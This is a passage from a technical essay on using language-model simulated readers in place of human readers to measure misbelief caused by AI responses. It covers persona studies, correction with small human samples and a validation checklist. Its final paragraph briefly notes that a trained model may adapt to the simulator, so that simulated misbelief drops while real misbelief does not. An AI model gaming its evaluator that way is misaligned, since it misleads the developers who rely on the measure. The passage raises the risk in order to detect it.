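The researchers conclude that models that do worse on the questions imitate students better. The Gemma models fit this pattern, but Llama doesn't. It was slightly worse at maths than the larger Gemma model in the table, but much worse at imitating students. Both Qwen models were far better at maths than Llama, yet they also imitated students better. Something else about the Gemma models may matter, such as how closely they follow a description of a student.

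These correlations show that the simulated and real classes found many of the same questions hard. Estimating an absolute misbelief rate would also require the simulated classes to make as many mistakes as real ones, which the correlations don't show.

Combining models helped a little. On twelfth-grade questions, averaging three Gemma models gave a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best single model, but averaging all ten models gave only 0.74. Giving different first names to the simulated students in a class of 50 raised Gemma 2's correlation by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the grade, and the researchers can't say why.

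A mixture of models was also the only approach that worked in a study of reading, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study looked at which questions separate strong readers from weak ones, which test designers measure by correlating success on one question with the total score. The equivalent for a reader quiz would be finding which responses mislead mainly weak readers, as the technical ending of response D probably would.

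Chen and colleagues simulated 168 people by having each of 42 models answer 793 Cambridge reading questions in four ways: with no role, and as a weak, an average and a strong test-taker. Among questions at the same exam level, the simulated figures correlated with the real ones at 0.231. The correlation was 0.210 with only the 42 models without a role, and averaged −0.006 with only the four versions of a single model. Nearly all the useful variation therefore came from differences between models.

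Only 8 of the 42 models scored lowest as a weak reader, higher as an average one and highest as a strong one. If the order were random, about 7 would have done so. On average, models scored 0.56 percentage points higher as a strong reader than as a weak one.

### Simulated groups are too alike

A simulated group can match real readers' average score and still miss many of the mistakes they make, because its members are too similar. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each model 536 attempts at a test of 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had taken. The pupils produced 267 different combinations of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five, and 64 percent of its attempts were perfect.

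The instructions partly explain this, because they always specified the answers of a typical student. If 55 percent of people believe "fewer colds" after reading response A, the typical reader believes it, so a model that predicts that reader perfectly will choose "fewer" every time. The simulated misbelief rate would then be 100 percent. If 40 percent believed it and 50 percent chose the right answer, the simulated rate would be zero.

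Giving each simulated reader a different persona doesn't solve the problem. Real people who fit the same description still disagree, partly because their answers depend on what comes to mind at the time. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a description should predict a simulated person's answers only about as well as it predicts a real person's, and reports that the tested models' answers varied too little. More detailed personas don't help much either. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), simulated answers varied less than human ones and used fewer of the available options. For 28 outcomes in one dataset, the model gave the same answer for every participant.

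*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) measured the spread of simulated consumers' opinions about visual marketing. The standard deviation of one model's answers was about a third of the human figure, and rose to 40–49 percent of it when the researchers supplied evidence from real people. Changing the model, the prompt or the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, didn't close the gap.

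If simulated readers vary less than real ones, a quiz could greatly underestimate how many people misunderstand a text. Suppose readers' care and knowledge follow a bell curve, and readers misunderstand a text if they fall below a certain level. If 12 percent of real readers misunderstand, that cut-off is 1.17 standard deviations below average. In a simulated group with the same average but only 40 percent of the spread, the same cut-off is 2.94 of that group's standard deviations below average, so only 0.2 percent misunderstand.

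| Share of people who misunderstand | Share of simulated readers with 40% of the spread |
|---|---|
| 55% | 62% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.002% |

Simulated readers reproduce common misunderstandings, and can even make them look more common than they are, but they miss rare ones. A group of 1,000 simulated readers would make about two mistakes on a response that misleads 12 percent of people, and probably none on one that misleads 5 percent, so both responses would look harmless. If the simulated readers are also more careful than people on average, they can miss even fairly common mistakes.

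### Describing what a person can't do

Zhou and colleagues got much better results from detailed profiles. They divided the fraction test into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and specified which ones each simulated pupil had mastered, which allows 32 profiles. In one version all the profiles were equally likely, and in another they were as common as among the real pupils. The table shows the results for three of the eight model set-ups. The error is the root mean square difference between simulated and real pass rates.

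| Model | Instructions | Rank correlation with real pass rates | Error in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | Typical student | 0.33 | 47 points |
| | Equally likely profiles | 0.87 | 20 points |
| | Profiles in real proportions | 0.90 | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | Typical student | 0.82 | 26 points |
| | Equally likely profiles | 0.83 | 22 points |
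| | Profiles in real proportions | 0.89 | 9 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Typical student | 0.41 | 38 points |
| | Equally likely profiles | 0.74 | 36 points |
| | Profiles in real proportions | 0.73 | 35 points |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, equally likely profiles increased the number of answer combinations from 5 to 133 but hardly improved the ranking of the questions. The error fell sharply only when the profiles had realistic proportions. Zhou and colleagues estimated those proportions from the same 536 pupils whose results they were trying to reproduce, so a developer without such data should expect a smaller improvement. One of the weakest models, Qwen 3.5 27B, performed only about as well as an average pupil even when its profile had every skill mastered, so a weak model may be unable to imitate a strong reader.

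Fractions are also unusually easy to divide into skills. For a reader quiz, the organisers might list whether a reader understands "incidence", reads to the end, and notices that a reply about how long colds last doesn't say how many there were. The last item almost determines the answer, because a model will choose "fewer" for someone who misses the omission. The misbelief rate will therefore depend mostly on how many such people the organisers include in the group, and they can learn the right number only from human readers.

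Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, built learner profiles from pupils' answers in a British maths dataset. A statistical method sorted the pupils into five groups, and a language model described each group from the questions its pupils found unusually easy or hard. The "Conceptual Reasoner", for example, understands why dividing by a fraction makes a number bigger but can't work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. A second model forecast what share of each group would choose each option. A formula fitted to real difficulty figures turned these forecasts into difficulty predictions for other questions.

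The predictions explained 69 percent of the variation in difficulty, compared with 53 percent for an earlier method, but the earlier result came from 327 questions and the new one from 900. Krishnan and Savelka also didn't try their method without the profiles, so it is unclear how much the profiles contributed.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, blames much of the trouble on using chatbots to play people. A chatbot is further trained to be a good assistant, while a base model has learned only to continue text written by many different people. Kang has a base model write a life story and then answer survey questions as the story's author. This method reproduced the spread of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys better than earlier persona methods. It also reproduced how people favour their own political side in games about sharing money.

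Opinion questions have no correct answer for the model to suppress, so these results don't show that life stories would help with a factual quiz. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that base models also struggle to "unknow" things. It suggests having a supervisor model estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. If the supervisor estimates that one in five retired bus drivers knows that the supplement doesn't prevent colds, one in five simulated drivers would be allowed to use that knowledge. The result depends on how accurately the supervisor estimates what people know.

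### Forecasting mistakes instead of making them

A model can forecast other people's answers without having to answer as if it knew less. Zhang's scenes also suggest that forecasting is easier than playing a character. Ten of the 11 open models recognised in at least 87 percent of scenes that a character couldn't understand the foreign speech, but they still had the character repeat what it had heard.

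Small models aren't always good at tracking what someone else knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on short stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. The models had to complete a sentence about where the owner thinks the object is. Only 14 reliably took into account whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Larger models tended to do better, but tracking what a character knows is a different task from predicting how people will misread a text.

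Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, compared two ways of using models to predict question difficulty on two US medical licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. Six open models judged which of two questions examinees would find harder. Thirteen models answered the questions without imitating examinees, and the researchers recorded each model's confidence in each option. The table shows how well each kind of information ranked new questions by difficulty.

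| Information used | Doctors' exam | Physician assistants' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features, such as question length | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Simple features and models' own answers | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Simple features and forecasts | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| All three | 0.447 | 0.480 |

Forecasts did slightly better than the models' own answers, and combining the two helped a little, but with 201 and 158 test questions, both gains may be due to chance. A single difficulty rating per question from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best combination, at 0.443 and 0.488.

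Most of the open models predicted difficulty more accurately when they compared two questions than when they rated each one from 0 to 100. Comparison would suit a developer, who could show a model responses A and B and ask which would leave more people believing "fewer colds". But the best open model picked the harder question only 64 percent of the time overall, and more than 80 percent of the time when the two differed greatly in difficulty.

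In *Take Out Your Calculators*, however, models' direct estimates of the percentage of students who would get a question right barely correlated with real results (−0.14 to 0.14). One of those models, Qwen2.5 32B, gave difficulty ratings that correlated with students' results at 0.56 on SAT maths in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so a developer should test the exact wording of a forecasting prompt against some human answers before relying on it.

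When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings across the student roles, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, not to successful role-play.

The ratings in that study also fell within a narrow range, and the more advanced models underestimated how hard students found the questions. If forecasts of misbelief rates were off in the same way, they might still be good enough to rank responses, but not to enforce a fixed limit.

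## How many human readers can simulated ones replace?

Simulated readers are very cheap, but so far they have replaced few real ones. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) added simulated answers to those of 100 people and got results that were at best as precise as a survey of 114 people. The gain depends far more on how well the model predicts people's answers than on how many answers it produces.

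### What model-made labels cost

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 5,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, for $416. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, plus $6.14 for another model that first picked out the comments about immigration. People cost 8.3 cents per comment and GPT-5.2 about 0.1 cents. In 2023, Google researchers estimated only a tenfold saving on preference labels.

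Classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's cheap labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human ones. But this worked only when the model answered the same two questions as the people: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When a single question combined the two, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2 percent of the comments as hostile instead of 21.8 percent. Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to label the test comments.

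Preference labels can be automated too, so a fair comparison is between human quizzes and human preferences, or between simulated quizzes and simulated preferences. The table shows both comparisons for ten responses to one prompt. The human costs come from the earlier budget. The simulated costs are based on an assumed price of 1 cent for a model to read a response, which is ten times the price of a TikTok comment.

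| Ten responses to one prompt | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels for five pairs | $8.75 | $0.10 |
| One quiz reading of each response | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Writing the quiz question (by a person in both cases) | $33.33 | $33.33 |

The quiz costs about five times as much as the preference labels when people are the readers. That ratio rises to more than 300 when a model replaces them, because a person still has to write the question.

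### Why more simulated answers don't remove bias

Suppose 55 percent of people believe "fewer colds" after reading response A, but only 40 percent of simulated readers do. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 30 to 50 percent with 100 simulated readers, and 39 to 41 percent with 10,000. The larger sample makes the estimate look more certain, but it is still about 15 points too low.

A sample of 11 real people is also typically off by about 15 points, because its standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 11) = 0.15. An unlimited number of these simulated answers is therefore about as accurate as 11 real ones.

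A model may replace more people when ranking responses than when measuring misbelief rates. The easily misled model in an earlier example overstated the rates for responses A and B by 30 and 18 points, so it can replace about three people for estimating either rate. But it overstated the difference between the two rates by only 12 points, so it can replace about 25 people per response for estimating that difference.

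Very large simulated samples can also make differences look real when people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

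### Counting the people a model is worth

A developer doesn't know how biased a model will be on a new question, but can estimate it from questions that people have already answered. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn this into an "effective human sample size":

1. Collect similar questions that many people have answered, and simulate a large number of answers to each.
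2. For each question, use the first k simulated answers to calculate a confidence interval for the human average. Widen it by doubling the variance, because an ordinary interval is too narrow for a biased model at any k.
3. Count how many of these intervals miss the human average. With few answers, the intervals are wide and rarely miss. With many, they close in on the model's own average and miss more often.
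4. Find the largest k for which no more than 2.5 percent miss, at that k and at every smaller one. Divide it by two to undo the doubling.

The limit is 2.5 percent instead of the usual 5 because the human average also comes from a sample, and errors in it can hide up to half of the misses.

Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed number of staff. A few calls reach different people, but thousands of calls keep reaching the same ones.

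On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo came third, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini. On 412 maths questions for pupils aged 11 to 14, every model was equivalent to around 20 people or fewer. The maths questions are closer to a reader quiz, because they have right answers and the model has to imitate people who get them wrong.

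Even these values are generous, because the experiments used cautious intervals with an extra margin for small samples. At a value of 20 on the maths questions, that margin alone adds 52 percentage points on each side, whereas an ordinary interval from 20 real pupils extends at most 22 points. Ordinary intervals would have missed more often and given smaller values.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar name, "equivalent sample size", for the amount of human data another algorithm must train on to predict as well as the language model. The two figures aren't comparable.

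### Correcting simulated answers with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. For response A, it could work like this (the figures are invented):

1. The organisers simulate 1,000 readers, each from a description of a person's age, education and reading habits. Of these, 40 percent choose "fewer colds".
2. They quiz 50 real people, drawn at random from the population that the descriptions represent. Of these, 54 percent choose "fewer".
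3. They simulate the same 50 people from their descriptions, and 44 percent choose "fewer". The simulation is therefore 10 points too low for people whose real answers are known.
4. They add those 10 points to the 40 percent from the first step, which gives 50 percent.

The result is lower than the 54 percent measured in people because the model predicted that these 50 people were slightly easier to mislead than the population as a whole (44 percent compared with 40). This adjustment helps if the model accurately predicts who is easy to mislead, but otherwise it only adds noise.

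Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the model's answers a weight, λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for everyone).

With λ = 1, the estimate is 50 percent, as above. With λ = 0.5, it is 52 percent, and with λ = 0, it is the human average. The method sets the weight λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human answers alone.

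The weight made a large difference for Krsteski and colleagues. They simulated answers to a US dietary survey and two Pew opinion questions, mostly with small models, and used 100 real answers for the correction. The four simulation methods were off by an average of 35 to 86 percent without the correction, and by 3 to 5 percent with the correction and the best weight. But most of that accuracy came from the 100 people, whose answers alone would have given a reasonable estimate. Adding the simulated answers made the estimates as good as those from 101 to 107 people on average, and 114 in the best case. With full weight on the model, the estimates were only as good as those from 57 to 68 people.

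The correction fails if the organisers have already trained the simulator on the same people's answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond the Mean*, using a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They trained a model on the answers of 74 participants, then used the same 74 for the correction. A model that has memorised people's answers shows almost no error on those people, so the correction changes little. One trained model put average belief in the false claims at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 4. The correction moved this to 1.58, but the true figure was 2.04.

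Organisers therefore have to divide their human answers between training and correction. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for correction.

### How much each person counts for

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. With n human answers and N simulated ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is

λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n.

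Unlimited simulation makes the first term vanish. The best weight is then the covariance of human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones, and the formula reduces to

(1 − ρ²) × Var(human) / n.

Each person therefore counts as 1/(1 − ρ²) people. The table applies this to the earlier example, which needed 118 readers per response to tell misbelief rates of 30 and 15 percent apart. The correlations in the table are illustrations, not measurements from a reader quiz.

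| Correlation (ρ) | Each person counts as | Readers needed per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 118 |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 43 |

Published correlations between simulated and human responses are mostly about 0.35 or lower. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 100,000 simulated decisions with 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35.

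The COVID-19 survey is the closest of these studies to a quiz about false beliefs. Choi and colleagues scored how well each participant told true claims from false ones, and correlated that score with the score of the participant's simulated counterpart. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.37 across six methods. At 0.37, each person would count as 1.16 people. Each score averages up to 36 answers, so a single quiz answer is probably harder to predict.

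With very few human readers, the gain may be even smaller, because the organisers have to estimate the best weight from those same readers. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that errors in the weight make the final estimate less precise.

### A perfect forecast of the misbelief rate is not enough

Suppose a developer wants to know a model's average misbelief rate over many responses and has one person read each response. As in an earlier example, the rates average 22.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between responses. Suppose also that a simulator perfectly predicts each response's rate.

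The variance of one person's answer is 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.174. Differences between responses account for only 0.0225, or 13 percent, of that. The rest comes from differences between readers of the same response, which this simulator doesn't predict. The simulator's correlation with people's answers is √0.13, or 0.36, so each person counts as only 1.15 people. Getting close to 2.78 would require predicting which individual readers will answer wrongly.

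For a label on a single response, the perfect forecast doesn't help the correction, because it is the same for every reader and so has zero correlation with their answers. A developer who knew that the forecasts were perfect wouldn't need any more readers, but prediction-powered inference protects against a bad simulator by using forecasts only to the extent that the human answers to that question can confirm them.

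A developer who needs thousands of labels has to rely on the simulator more than that. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for doing so. Researchers collect both human and simulated answers for a sample of items, estimate how the simulator's error depends on the item, and subtract the expected error from the simulated answers for all other items. If simulated readers underestimated misbelief by 20 points whenever a response ended in jargon, the developer could add 20 points to the estimate for every such response. The developer then pays for only a few thousand human readings, however many labels are needed, but the correction works only if the remaining responses resemble the ones people read.

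### Sending only some responses to people

Another way to save money is to let a model label everything and have people relabel the cases it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this for preference labels:

1. GPT-4o chose the better response in every pair.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and looked for pairs where its scores didn't support GPT-4o's choice.
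3. They reversed the choices that the reward model contradicted most strongly and used human labels for the next most doubtful ones.
4. They trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the least doubtful of GPT-4o's choices. Then they repeated the process.

On the HH-RLHF dataset, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of the pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent of the pairs. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on the Reddit summaries, as when the researchers picked pairs at random.

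Those percentages are probably too optimistic, because the experiment used altered human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels in the existing datasets, without collecting new ones. They then reversed the 20 to 25 percent of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions and treated the result as the truth. This made the "human" labels unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Real raters are less consistent, so a developer would probably need more of their labels.

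Choosing cases carefully doesn't always help, either. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of picking the most informative comments to label, and none was reliably better than picking at random. A developer could also train a separate model to select in advance which cases go to people, known as routing, but that model would also have to detect mistakes without knowing the right answer.

Nobody appears to have tested selective labelling on reader quizzes, and it may not work as well there. The method of Xu and colleagues finds labels that don't fit the general pattern. If a simulated reader never infers that a supplement prevents colds from a statement that it shortens them, it will give a harmless score to every response with that kind of omission. The reward model will learn those scores without any contradiction, and none of the responses will go to people. Some of the human readings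 therefore have to go to responses chosen at random.

### How to check a simulated reader

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and simulated readers flag a misleading response for 100 of the prompts. A check could go as follows:

1. **Choose the prompts.** Pick 25 of the 100 flagged prompts and 50 of the other 900, at random within each group. Make sure that both groups include well-known topics as well as trials published after the simulator's training, since the simulator may answer the well-known ones from memory.
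2. **Recruit new readers.** Have 25 people read each response, including some who read poorly. None of them should have contributed to the simulator's training or instructions. This takes 3,750 readings, or $3,750 at the earlier price of $1 each, before screening.
3. **Compare the rankings.** Count how often people and simulated readers find the same response more misleading. Even a perfect simulator won't always agree with people, because 25 readers per response sometimes get the ranking wrong.
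4. **Compare the rates.** Calculate the average gap between human and simulated misbelief rates. Each flagged prompt stands for 4 prompts and each of the others for 18, so weight them accordingly. A large gap rules out using the simulator to enforce a fixed limit, even if its rankings are good.
5. **Look for patterns in the errors.** Compare the gaps for different kinds of omission and different groups of readers.

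The last step matters because simulated readers can score well overall and still be seriously biased. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which model-made labels were 90 percent accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by about 30 percent. This can happen when the errors are related to what is being studied. A simulated reader that is right about everything except omissions would have this problem.

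Only the 50 unflagged prompts protect against problems that the simulator misses, and that protection is limited. Even if people find nothing wrong with them, up to 6 percent of the 900 could still have a misleading response, because a sample of 50 would miss a problem that common about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 prompts and 15,000 readings.

The developer should repeat the full check after switching simulators, changing the simulator's instructions or moving to a new subject. If the developer changes the instructions because of one check's results, the next check needs different prompts and readers. Otherwise, it will only show that the new instructions fit the prompts and readers from the earlier check.

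The developer also needs new human readings after training the main model, even if the simulator stays the same, because the model may have adapted to it. After each major round of training, the developer can run the smaller before-and-after test described earlier. If the simulated misbelief rate has fallen much more than the human rate, the developer should repeat the full check with responses from the new model.
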